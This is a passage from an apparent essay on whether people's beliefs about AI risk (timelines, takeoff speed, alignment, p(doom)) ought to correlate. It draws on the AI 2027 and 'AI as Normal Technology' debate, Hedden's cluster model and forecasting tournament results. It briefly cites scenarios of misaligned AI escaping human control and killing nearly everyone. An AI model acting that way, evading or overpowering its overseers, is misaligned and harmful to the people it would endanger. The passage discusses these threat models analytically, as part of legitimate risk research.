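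Heninger's only other evidence was a graph from Twitter that seemed to show that answers to two doom-related questions were correlated, with most people near one extreme or the other. The graph came with a warning that it was "chock full of huge outrageous errors", and he gave it little weight.

To test this better, he suggested also using his survey of safety researchers to check whether people who are pessimistic about AI are pessimistic in other fields. For climate change, he suggested asking questions with no obvious connection to one another, such as how much the Asian monsoon would weaken with 1°C of warming and how much carbon dioxide the United States will emit in 2040. If even those answers correlated, a detailed model of the world would be a poor explanation of the pattern.

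For AI, he suggested randomly choosing a pessimistic or optimistic answer to each of the nine questions, then trying to write a plausible future that fits those answers. If most of the 512 combinations make sense, people who consider only the two extremes are overlooking many plausible futures.

### The case for a shared model

Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, replied to Heninger that timelines, takeoff speeds and p(doom) "really should be heavily correlated". He was a little surprised that people's views on them didn't correlate more. If AGI arrives soon and improves quickly, the world has less time to prepare, react and correct mistakes. People dispute how timelines and takeoff speed affect each other, but either one is a reason to change p(doom).

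Leo Gao said his answers to most of the nine questions correlate because they come from one underlying model, and the questions are different ways of probing it. Being able to argue about each question separately doesn't mean that most combinations of answers are coherent. He added that a group good at finding the truth should come to agree on most questions, leaving only a few real disputes.

Arithmetic partly supports this reply. If a catastrophe requires several things to go wrong, anyone with a very high p(doom) must expect all of them to go wrong. A very worried person should then give uniformly pessimistic answers, however she reached them. An optimist needs only one of those things to go right, so optimists should differ about which one it will be, and an optimist who expects all of them to go right has more to explain. But if there are several separate routes to catastrophe, such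 as misalignment and misuse, the reverse holds, because an optimist has to think every route unlikely while a pessimist needs only one to be likely.

Gao's own answers are less uniform than a general factor of doom would predict. He leaned towards short timelines and a fast takeoff, expected corrigibility to be hard, and put the chance of extinction above 90% if nobody solves alignment. But he didn't expect teaching an AI values to be hard. He thought simple alignment failures were already happening, depending on what counts as simple, and that designing good governance would be relatively easy, enforcement aside.

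This looks like reasoning from a model. Still, Gao thought none of the good news would help much, because teaching values was irrelevant to the ways he expected things to go wrong, the early failures wouldn't change enough minds, and good rules would be hard to enforce. Each point may be right. But someone who had already decided on the conclusion could also admit good news and then explain why it doesn't matter, so we can't tell from his answers alone how he reached them.

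Heninger's random combinations are a better test of whether mixed answers are incoherent. Suppose AGI arrives by 2030 but improves slowly afterwards. Suppose also that good values are fragile and hard to teach, and that an AI that escaped human control would probably kill everyone, but that AIs readily accept correction and the first failures are small. Finally, suppose nobody knows what good rules for AI research would look like, though governments could enforce almost any rule because few factories make the chips. This future mixes good and bad news without contradiction. Other combinations are harder to reconcile. A very fast takeoff leaves little time for small failures to come first, unless they happen in weaker systems before it begins. So Gao is right that the answers constrain one another, but most of the constraints seem weak.

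### Pessimistic views that the model does not explain

In his reply to Heninger, Richard Korzekwa proposed that the shared model is the view that AGI is an "attractor state", meaning that current research will lead there by default, with relatively little warning. He thought this view explains pessimism about timelines, takeoff speed, the difficulty of alignment, the consequences of failing at the first attempt, and the difficulty of coordinating a response. He gave it substantial credence himself.

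He then listed four more views that often accompany these, and said he wasn't sure why they should:

- "Warning shots", which are early accidents that alert people to the danger, won't improve anyone's behaviour at all.
- Somebody somewhere will almost certainly spend heavily on building AGI, even against a serious effort to prevent it.
- Narrow AI, which is good at only some kinds of task, will make basically no difference to how things turn out.
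- Computing power will almost certainly go on getting cheaper at about the rate it has so far.

The attractor view partly supports some of these. If AGI is easy to reach, more people will be able to build it, and if it arrives soon, narrow AI will have little time to matter. But Korzekwa thought people held these views more strongly than the attractor view would justify. As he saw it, they expected coordination to fail because the institutions involved were incapable of it, whether or not AGI came suddenly, and they thought hardly anything short of a superintelligence could steer the world. A broader premise, that aligning anything is hard, including institutions and civilisations, would explain part of the list. He still found the overall case for strong correlations "iffy".

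Unlike the other claims, the claim about computing power is more a reason for the attractor view than a consequence of it, because it supports short timelines. It is also optimistic about technology, as short timelines are. A generally pessimistic person might expect engineers to fail as well as governments. So a general factor of doom, if one exists, must differ from ordinary pessimism by pushing each answer towards whatever makes catastrophe more likely.

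Kokotajlo basically agreed with Korzekwa that the four views should correlate only mildly with views on timelines and takeoff, and that someone should measure the actual correlation to see how far people have a general doom bias. This concession matters because a shared model would not explain a strong correlation. In a later review of the essay, a reader called Noosphere89 also accepted that some correlation is reasonable, but thought that people probably rely too much on a general factor of doom.

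A survey could make the comparison among people who already agree about the attractor view. Suppose 100 researchers are equally convinced of it. Sixty think warning shots will change nothing, and sixty think computing power will keep getting cheaper on trend. If they settled the two questions separately, about 36 would hold both views. If 55 did, something besides the attractor view would be connecting the two. Clearer Thinking found that one factor dominated people's answers on 16 public concerns about AI, but that kind of result can't show whether people share a model or are generally pessimistic.

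### Two worldviews from 2025

In April 2025, two widely read works set out views roughly like the two groupings that Field found among experts. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, describes a scenario in which AI rapidly reaches superintelligence, meaning it becomes much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI to electricity and the internet.

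Narayanan and Kapoor make the boldest case for treating such views as wholes. In a later guide to AI as Normal Technology, they call both worldviews coherent and warn that anyone who mixes them may end up with an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". They add that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong "wholesale" than slightly wrong. They would then be like Joshi's engineer, who got all her answers wrong because of one wrong number.

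Their core premise is that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when companies develop it, and that deployment gives people many chances to shape the results. Gradual economic change follows fairly directly from this premise, because better AI doesn't by itself remove the legal and organisational obstacles to using it. But their optimism about safety needs a different argument, that people can control AI systems without aligning them and that this isn't particularly hard. The guide says that the two arguments barely overlap past a few basic premises, and that a reader can coherently accept one without the other. Their prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events could also be wrong without affecting the argument about deployment. So their worldview contains at least two or three separate claims.

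*AI 2027* describes a scenario with two endings. An AI company automates its own research during 2027 and reaches superintelligence in about a year. When signs of misalignment appear, a committee votes on whether to keep racing against China or slow down. In one ending, the company keeps racing, and misaligned AIs kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, it pauses for a few months, switches to a safer design, and aligns its systems. Both endings have the same timeline up to the vote and a very fast takeoff, so the timeline and takeoff speed don't determine whether alignment succeeds or what governments do.

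How the team wrote AI 2027 bears on Heninger's question of whether the conclusion or the specific answers come first. In AXRP's podcast interview *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the team forecast computing power early on and put the results into the story. For the AIs' goals, they wrote out several hypotheses and used the most likely one, though Lifland recalled giving it only about a 10% or 20% chance. This is close to what Heninger recommends. The timeline and takeoff forecasts came later and mainly explained reasoning already in the story, because changing the dates would have required so much rewriting.

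The team also ran something like Heninger's test with mixed combinations. They tried for a while to write a good ending in which alignment takes much longer than a few months and governments slow down for long enough to solve it, but they couldn't make the politics realistic. This is some evidence that "alignment is very hard" and "governments cope" are hard to combine realistically, as Gao would expect. But the evidence depends on the team's view of how governments behave in a race, which is separate from any judgement about how AI works.

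Forecasters can also agree on a date and disagree about what follows. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Thoughts on AI 2027* compares the AI 2027 team's timelines with those on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Both sites had a median date for AGI of 2031, not radically later than Lifland's forecast for superhuman coding, but their users were less convinced that superintelligence would follow.

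The *AI 2027* team replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The team says the main disagreement is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make better AI systems, which make better ones still, and then disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims. The dispute over whether control is enough follows from that disagreement, since the team accepts that control might work indefinitely on AI that stayed weak and had few goals of its own. The dispute over how fast people adopt AI mostly doesn't follow from it, because the team relies there on present habits, citing a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The team also argues that people should prepare early even if transformative AI is a problem for their children's generation, an argument that doesn't require recursive self-improvement to come soon.

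The team holds several views that don't follow from its core premise, and they all point the same way. This is only mild evidence of a general factor, because anyone writing a rebuttal picks out the points they disagree with. The team also agrees with many of its opponents' policy proposals and calls these opponents "maybe 75% allies".

Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a later joint statement by five members of the two camps, is the best evidence so far that a core premise accounts for much of their disagreement. They define "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, faster and more cheaply. Both camps think AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and both think the world would not be normal at all if companies developed and deployed it within a decade. They disagree about whether that will happen. When they assume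 the same answer, much of their other disagreement disappears, as we would expect if their other answers depend on this one.

They also agree that alignment is unsolved, that AI systems will continue to be misaligned on the current trajectory, and that a secret burst of rapid AI progress could be catastrophic. So Narayanan and Kapoor, unlike Victor, don't give the optimistic answer to every question. The three *AI 2027* contributors don't share one timeline either. When they wrote the statement, their median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035. The statement grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where participants from both camps looked for strongly held disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none. Five people can't represent everyone in their camps, but they show that people who know a worldview well can accept some of its claims without accepting them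 all.

Their readers may find that harder. The guide to AI as Normal Technology reports a surge of interest after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor found this strange, because they expect AI's effects to be gradual even if capabilities keep improving rapidly. Some of the new readers may have had a sensible reason, since weaker AI is probably less dangerous. Others seem to have treated "progress is slowing" and "AI is a normal technology" as a single reassuring view.

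The word "normal" makes it easy to treat separate predictions about AI as one. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, thinks the most urgent disagreements about AI policy are fundamentally about whether AI is normal. His examples of what is normal for a new technology include financial bubbles, job losses followed by growth, a dangerous early period before regulation catches up, and arms races between attack and defence that settle into a balance. Someone could expect the job market to recover as it did after the tractor and still doubt that defences against engineered viruses will keep up with attacks.

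## The opposing argument: clusters can form around the truth

Someone whose beliefs about AI don't all follow from one premise has another defence against Joshi, which is that her beliefs may match other people's because they are true. Hedden makes this case about politics in *The Rational Partisan*. He grants for the sake of argument that the disputed political questions are orthogonal, but still concludes that people who find themselves in one of several clusters should become more confident that all their beliefs are true.

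### How independent thinkers form a cluster

Hedden adapts the reasoning behind the Condorcet jury theorem. According to this eighteenth-century result, if jurors judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority verdict of a large enough jury is almost certain to be right.

His model has a large population and a list of yes-or-no questions. A few people, picked at random, are potential opinion leaders. Everyone else either follows a leader or thinks independently. Each follower picks a leader at random and copies all of that leader's answers. Independent thinkers, who include the leaders, all have the same probability p, above 0.5, of getting any question right. Whether one of them gets a question right is independent of how they do on other questions and of how other independent thinkers do.

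Answering n questions is then like tossing a coin n times, where heads is the right answer and the coin slightly favours heads. The probability that a thinker gives one particular set of answers, with m right and n − m wrong, is

p^m (1 − p)^(n − m).

Because p is larger than 1 − p, replacing a wrong answer with a right one always makes a set more probable. The set with every answer right is therefore the most probable, followed by the sets with one error, then those with two. In a large enough population, the fully correct set will also be the most common among the independent thinkers.

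Most of them will still get several questions wrong. With nine questions and a 0.6 chance of getting each one right, about half of them get five or six right. These people are spread thinly across 210 different combinations of answers, while everyone who gets all nine right has the same combination.

Followers also form clusters, around whatever views their leaders hold. Hedden concludes that if we find several clusters, we should think that one formed around the truth and the rest around leaders. Anyone who is right about everything is then almost certainly in a cluster, as Joshi's physicists were, so Hedden thinks that learning you are in one should raise your confidence.

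The result still holds if ability varies between people and between questions, provided it stays above 0.5. It also holds for questions with six possible answers, if people choose the right one more often than any other. Followers can outnumber independent thinkers, and the other clusters can come from groupthink instead of leaders. Followers needn't be irrational, since their leader is as accurate as they would have been alone. If leaders were better than average, following one would be sensible.

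### Whether the other cluster must be anti-reliable

Huemer and Joshi would ask how everyone in the other cluster managed to be wrong about everything. Hedden answers that they aren't wrong about everything, since liberals and conservatives agree, for example, that slavery should be illegal and that the United States shouldn't launch a nuclear attack on Britain. They even agree on some things that many libertarians dispute, such as seat-belt laws. Nobody treats these questions as political, because the two camps agree on them, so a list of political questions makes each camp's opponents look less reliable than they are.

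In the model, followers are as reliable as everyone else. If p is 0.6, a follower cluster should disagree with the truth cluster on about 40% of all questions. It is wrong on all of those, but only because the truth cluster is right on them. Joshi sometimes limits his claim to the disputed questions. Hedden replies that even on those questions, the other side's errors may be accidental rather than the result of a tendency towards error.

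This works better for a few disputes than for many. At p = 0.6, a leader has only a 0.026% chance of getting all nine questions wrong. It is more plausible that two camps who disagree on nine questions also agree on another thirteen or so that nobody thought to list. But then the people in the truth cluster must be right on all 22, and only about one independent thinker in 76,000 would be. Hedden's reply therefore works only if the agreed questions are much easier than the disputed ones. That is true of slavery, and probably of AI too. LeCun and Yampolskiy agree about what AI can do now and that human extinction would be unacceptable, and neither question is hard.

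### An example with a thousand people

Suppose 500 independent thinkers answer nine questions with p = 0.6. The formula gives these results:

| Set of answers | Chance that a thinker gives it | Expected number out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| All nine right | 1.01% | 5.0 |
| A particular set with one error | 0.67% | 3.4 |
| A particular set with two errors | 0.45% | 2.2 |
| All nine wrong | 0.03% | 0.1 |

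If 500 followers, split evenly between ten leaders, join the 500 independent thinkers, each follower cluster will have about fifty people, ten times as many as the truth cluster. A survey would easily find the ten follower clusters and would probably miss the truth cluster. With only 500 independent thinkers, it is also more likely than not that, by chance, more of them will hold one of the nine sets with a single error than hold the true set. Hedden avoids this by assuming a very large population. With 50,000 independent thinkers, about 504 would hold the true set and about 336 would hold each set with one error, so chance would hardly matter. He also says that the truth cluster need not be large or prominent, and that it may not be either of the two main American parties.

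About ten of the 1,000 people are right about everything. Five are independent thinkers and, on average, five are followers, since each leader has a 1% chance of being right about everything. Usually no leader is, but occasionally one is, along with fifty followers. The eleven clusters contain about 505 people, including all ten who are right. So learning that you are in a cluster raises your chance of being right about everything from about 1% to about 2%. Hedden is correct that the chance goes up, but it only doubles, because you have ruled out only being one of the independent thinkers with at least one error, who are about half the population.

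Hedden gives a much higher figure, around 0.5, for people in the "core" of one of two clusters, meaning those who give its most common set of answers. He assumes they have no evidence about which cluster formed around the truth, so he treats each as equally likely to have done so. In effect, he counts clusters instead of people, which in the example above would give one in eleven, or 9%, instead of 2%.

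The two methods agree when the clusters are the same size. If only one of the 500 independent thinkers were a leader, with five followers, there would be two clusters of about five people each, and a person in one of them would have about an even chance of being right on everything. But those clusters would contain only 2% of the population. When there are many followers, a person in a cluster is probably a follower, and the size of her cluster is evidence of this if she has a rough idea how good people are at such questions. For the truth cluster to reach fifty people, p would have to be about 0.77. So Hedden's figure is far too high for large clusters whose questions are hard, and many AI questions are hard.

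Hedden suggests that a cluster's shape could also help identify it. If we laid out all possible sets of answers with similar sets close together, and stacked the people who hold each set on top of it, the truth cluster would form a cone, because the number of people falls gradually as errors increase, here from 5.0 to 3.4 to 2.2. A follower cluster would form a cylinder, with fifty people on one set and only one or two on each neighbouring set.

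He offers this only as a proof of concept, because followers who copy most of their leader's answers would form a cone too. If each follower had a 90% chance of matching the leader on each answer, about 19 of the fifty would hold exactly the leader's set, and about two would hold each set that differed from it by one answer. Independent thinkers with p = 0.9 would form the same shape around the truth. Finding many people who share all but one or two of Nora's views would therefore not show that those people had reached their views independently.

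### Whether the assumptions hold for AI risk

Hedden thinks his conclusion needs only a good number of people who think independently and do better than chance on every question. Both conditions are doubtful for AI risk.

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament shows how people borrow one another's judgements. From June to October, 169 experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records on short-run questions, forecast the risks from AI, pathogens and nuclear weapons, and answered many shorter-run questions. Hadshar collected the teams' written arguments about AI timelines. One team supported earlier dates with forecasts by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the Metaculus community, and suggested that it might be wise to defer somewhat to people who had studied the question for longer. It also cited probabilities from Holden Karnofsky, whose summary drew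 partly on the method in Cotra's report.

Deferring in this way is reasonable, but it leaves fewer independent judgements than people. If the opinions of a thousand researchers rest on twenty independent judgements, the expected number of judgements that are right on all nine questions is 0.2, so a visible truth cluster would be unlikely.

According to *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, writers who expected a fast takeoff at first did not address many of the possible arguments for a slow one. When such arguments were published later, a number of people became much more sympathetic to a slow takeoff. If those people had been wrong before, their errors had a common source in what the earlier writing left out.

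People also choose their communities, while Hedden's followers choose a leader at random. About 42% of the tournament's experts and 9% of its superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that has long worked on AI risk, according to a passage quoted in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Choosing a leader you agree with could favour good leaders, but the effect is small. Suppose half of all leaders are right 80% of the time and the other half only guess. If you are right 60% of the time and pick a leader who agrees with you on one question, the chance that the leader is good rises from 50% to 53%.

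The other condition, that people beat chance on every question, also sometimes fails. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. If asked whether AI would solve one by 2030, most of these researchers would probably have wrongly answered no.

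A single question that independent thinkers tend to get wrong is enough to move the cluster away from the truth. Suppose each thinker has a 60% chance of being right on each of eight questions but only a 30% chance on a ninth. About 0.5% of them will be right on all nine, while 1.2% will be right on the first eight and wrong on the last. The most common set of answers then contains an error, even though people reached it independently. On a subject that keeps surprising nearly everyone, independent agreement is weaker evidence than Hedden's model implies.

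### Good judgement as a common cause

Hedden's truth cluster also can't explain correlations between answers. His independent thinkers are all equally reliable, and being right on one question doesn't make any of them more likely to be right on the next. If we surveyed only these people, the correlation between answers to different questions would be about zero, even though the true set of answers would be the most common. Knowing one person's date for AGI would not help us guess her view of alignment. Good judgement can explain correlations only if some people have more of it than others.

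Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI and a well-known writer on AI risk, made a similar argument in *The Correct Contrarian Cluster* (2009). He thinks contrarian opinions, which reject the majority or establishment view, can go together for two reasons. The first is that some people are more willing to contradict others. He guessed, without experimental evidence, that someone who thinks explosives brought down the World Trade Center is more likely than average to believe in homeopathy. The second is that some people think carefully and sometimes find that the majority is wrong, and these people will tend to be right about other things as well.

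The same belief can come from either source. Yudkowsky's example is the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, according to which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. If someone accepts it after learning the physics and weighing the arguments, Yudkowsky would expect them to be an atheist too. If they accept it because parallel worlds sound exciting, he would expect them to be more open to homeopathy.

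Differences in judgement produce correlations, but fairly weak ones. Suppose half the population is right 90% of the time and the other half guesses. The overall chance of a right answer is 70%, rising to 76% among people who got one earlier question right and 84% among those who got three right. If "yes" is the right answer to two questions, people's answers to them will correlate at only 0.19. Even if half the population were always right and the other half guessed, the correlation would be 0.33, which is lower than all four political correlations listed earlier. So good judgement could contribute to a strong cluster but probably couldn't create one alone. It also can't explain two opposed clusters, as Huemer noted, so it might account for Nora's views or Victor's but not both.

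Yudkowsky suggested finding people with good judgement by asking ten thousand intellectuals about a long list of contrarian views. Three answers he considered certain would serve as anchors: atheism, many-worlds, and the rejection of philosophical zombies (imagined beings physically identical to us but without consciousness). If people who gave all three answers were also much more likely than other contrarians to believe in cold fusion, he would take another look at cold fusion. He also suggested searching the answers statistically for a "correctness factor". He had never heard of anyone running such a survey.

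Yudkowsky saw that his anchors had more in common with one another than with subjects like diet, so being right about the anchors might not predict being right about those subjects. Using more varied anchors would make it more likely that one was wrong. A reader who couldn't follow the mathematics of quantum mechanics objected that many-worlds wasn't certain for him, since the experts disagreed about it. Another reader pointed out that announcing the anchors encourages people to profess them to look rational.

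That last problem would be severe for AI risk, because someone could pick up atheism, many-worlds and a high p(doom) from Yudkowsky's own essays. His survey would then seem to show that people with "good judgement" are worried about AI, when it had only identified his readers. He wrote that "meta should be spice, not meat", and preferred to examine the arguments themselves.

### What track records show

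Forecasts that have come true or failed make better anchors, because nobody has to assume which answers are right. The 2022 tournament was partly meant to collect such forecasts. Its median expert put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and of human extinction at 6%. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups' estimates differed most, in percentage points, on AI.

In the tournament, people who gave higher estimates for AI risk also tended to give higher estimates for biological and nuclear risks. This cluster could reflect general pessimism or a shared view about how fragile civilisation is. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months, despite incentives to share their best arguments.

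By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the organisers scored the forecasts on them in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. These questions covered subjects such as AI benchmarks, renewable energy and nuclear weapons. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend.

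The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares forecasters' short-run accuracy with their forecasts of several risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This counts against the idea that good judgement leads people towards one view of AI risk, because the most accurate forecasters should then tend to hold that view. The institute concludes that short-run accuracy so far gives only limited evidence about whose long-run forecasts to trust.

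This is evidence against a strong version of Yudkowsky's idea, but a weaker version could still be true. Luck affects scores on 38 questions, which pulls the measured correlation towards zero. If a quarter of the variation in scores came from lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.4 between skill and concern would show up as 0.2, and a true correlation of 0.2 would show up as 0.1. A sample of 169 people is usually large enough to distinguish 0.2 from chance, but not 0.1. Many of the questions also had nothing to do with AI. On 45 shorter-run indicators, the people most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly often, according to a finding quoted in the comments on the tournament's announcement. Questions that both camps answer similarly can't be used to tell which has better judgement.

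The AI questions did separate experts from superforecasters. Each figure below is the probability that a group gave to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
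| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave these outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters gave them 9.7%. The group that worried more about AI therefore did better, though both did badly. However, the four results mostly reflect one surprise, that language models improved faster than expected, so they don't count as four separate successes. Experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters in climate technology, and that made them less accurate. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters predicted $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50.

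The tournament also measured judgement by asking people to predict one another's forecasts. Those who did this best gave lower estimates for every catastrophic risk, but their skill may come from knowing what other people think rather than what will happen. One reader of the announcement offered contrary evidence. The forecasting group Samotsvety, the Metaculus community and the forecaster Peter Wildeford had all impressed the blogger Scott Alexander in his forecasting contests, and all three gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The reader admitted that this was a very small sample.

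Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a later survey that directly compared people with different timelines. The 421 participants forecast how AI would do in 2025. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. On benchmarks related to AI research, this half averaged −0.014, against 0.059 for people who expected such machines later. That gap was tiny compared with the range of individual scores, about −6 to 2, and could easily have been chance (p = 0.39).

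Epoch AI's explanation is that people can have long timelines without expecting slow progress on benchmarks, because they may doubt that benchmarks measure what matters. Ege Erdil, who expects AGI to take decades, disagrees with Eli Lifland of *AI 2027* partly on this point. So the survey tested expectations about benchmark progress, which people with short and long timelines often share.

Staff at AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, did well in the same survey. According to its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, three of them came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. However, this includes only staff who agreed to be named, and all three did worst on a benchmark where they had expected too much progress.

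People with short timelines have recently forecast AI progress more accurately. Todd compared forecasts with what happened over the past 18 months and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. Experts were closer, and *AI 2027* was among the most accurate, with events moving at 70–90% of the speed in its scenario. The comparison was informal and covered only selected forecasts, and Todd had himself argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. But the errors were large. Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was more than most forecasters expected, and by September it had scored 94%.

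This is good evidence that people with short timelines understood the speed of AI progress better than their critics did. It supports their views on alignment or governments only if people who judge speed well also judge those questions well, and the tournament found no sign that they do. Most experts are also still not very worried, even after being wrong about speed. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), experts gave a catastrophe involving AI a 0.3% chance by 2030 and 2% by 2050.

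To look for the connection more directly, the institute wants to identify the most accurate forecasters on AI progress and see what they believe about other topics, according to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. This is close to the survey Yudkowsky proposed, with real outcomes as the anchors. How far such records can be trusted over decades is still an open problem, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). The tournament's next questions will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022 the median superforecaster gave this a 1% chance and the median AI expert gave it 9%, though only five AI experts answered.

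## Which AI-risk beliefs ought to go together

Correlated beliefs about AI risk are suspicious only if the correlation is stronger than the direct evidence justifies. Unlike gun control and abortion, most AI-risk questions concern the same technology over the same few decades, so some of the answers should be correlated. How strongly varies a lot between pairs of questions and often depends on how a survey words them.

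### Timelines and p(doom)

Someone who is sure that AGI won't arrive by 2050 can't also expect AGI to cause a catastrophe by 2050. For any date,

P(catastrophe from AGI by then) = P(AGI by then) × P(catastrophe by then | AGI by then).

Recent figures for the first term come from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), by the Forecasting Research Institute, whose Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert puts the chance of AGI at 25% by 2039,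 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying each of these by 80% gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065.

Suppose Priya has these timelines and thinks that AGI, whenever it comes, has a 10% chance of quickly causing a catastrophe. Her p(doom) is 2% by 2039 and 8% by 2100. Leo agrees about the 10%, but he is 90% sure of AGI by 2039 and certain of it by 2100, so his figures are 9% and 10%. His p(doom) is 4.5 times Priya's by 2039, but only 1.25 times hers by 2100.

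Arithmetic strongly links people's timelines to their p(doom) by a near date. The link is weak if the date is 2100, unless someone doubts that AGI will arrive this century, and it nearly disappears if p(doom) has no date. If people with short timelines also have a much higher undated p(doom), they must think that AGI is more dangerous in general than other people do, or that it is more dangerous if it arrives early.

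The formula leaves out AI that causes a catastrophe without being AGI, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. Anyone who takes that risk seriously should have a p(doom) that depends somewhat less on timelines.

### How much difference speed makes

The panel has also forecast how much more dangerous AI would be if it came early. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the ninth wave of the survey, in May and June 2026, asked for forecasts under two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. A catastrophe meant that AI caused the deaths, within five years, of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period. The median experts gave these probabilities:

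| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that speed matters because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt, so even people who are not already worried link speed to danger. They disagreed about whether the damage would reach 10% of the population, since some expected smaller disasters to make governments act first.

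These figures show roughly how far a disagreement about speed alone should separate two people. Take someone who is 10% confident in rapid progress and, for simplicity, gives the other 90% to slow progress. If she accepts the medians, her probability of catastrophe by 2100 is

0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.8%.

Someone who is 90% confident in rapid progress gets 9.2%. His figure is a little over three times hers, and they need not disagree about anything except how fast progress will be.

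The camps are much further apart than that. In a 2023 adversarial collaboration between people worried about AI and sceptics, the groups' median probabilities of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 were 20% and 0.12%, a factor of about 167. Under the panel's medians, someone certain of rapid progress would put the risk only five times as high as someone certain of slow progress. Four disagreements as large as the threefold one, all in the same direction, would multiply to a factor of about 117. A gap as large as the one in 2023 therefore probably requires several large disagreements in the same direction, or a few enormous ones.

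The comparison is rough because the outcomes differ. An existential catastrophe is much worse than the death of 10% of the population, and slow progress might make such a catastrophe almost impossible. Speed would then affect existential risk more than the panel's figures suggest. The medians also summarize a group's beliefs, so they would not reveal whether some experts think speed makes no difference while others think it multiplies the risk by fifty.

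The calculation also leaves out a moderate scenario. In *Introducing LEAP*, which covers the panel's first forecasts in 2025, the average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would later choose rapid progress by 2030 as the scenario and 28% would choose slow progress. Treating those shares as probabilities leaves about half for moderate progress. If the risk under moderate progress is between 2% and 10%, the overall risk is between 3.8% and 7.8%. Most people who doubt rapid progress will put a lot of weight on the moderate scenario, which brings their overall risk estimates closer to those of people who expect rapid progress.

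The experts' other forecasts also depend on the speed of AI progress. Their median forecast for cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 is $46 billion if progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. When given no scenario for the speed of progress, they expect the number of authoritarian states among the world's ten largest economies to stay at about two until 2040. If progress is rapid, they see roughly a 25% chance that two of the eight that are now democracies will become authoritarian. In their written explanations, they mention attackers gaining an advantage over defenders, and better tools for surveillance and repression. A person who expects rapid progress therefore has a legitimate reason to worry more about cybercrime, authoritarianism and mass death together.

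The speed of AI progress seems to affect mainly the risk from AI, not the risk from other disasters. With rapid progress, the median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, of which AI accounts for about two-thirds. With slow progress, the implied total is about 7%, of which AI accounts for roughly 30%. Subtracting the AI risk leaves about 5% for other causes in both scenarios, although medians don't strictly subtract like this. If speed does mainly affect AI risk, it doesn't explain why people in the 2022 tournament who gave high estimates for AI risk also gave high ones for nuclear war.

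### Timelines and takeoff speed

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has argued that a slow takeoff would bring AGI sooner. He calls a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. This requires AI well short of AGI to already be very useful, and some of its uses will be in AI research. In a fast takeoff, earlier systems contribute little, so researchers reach AGI later.

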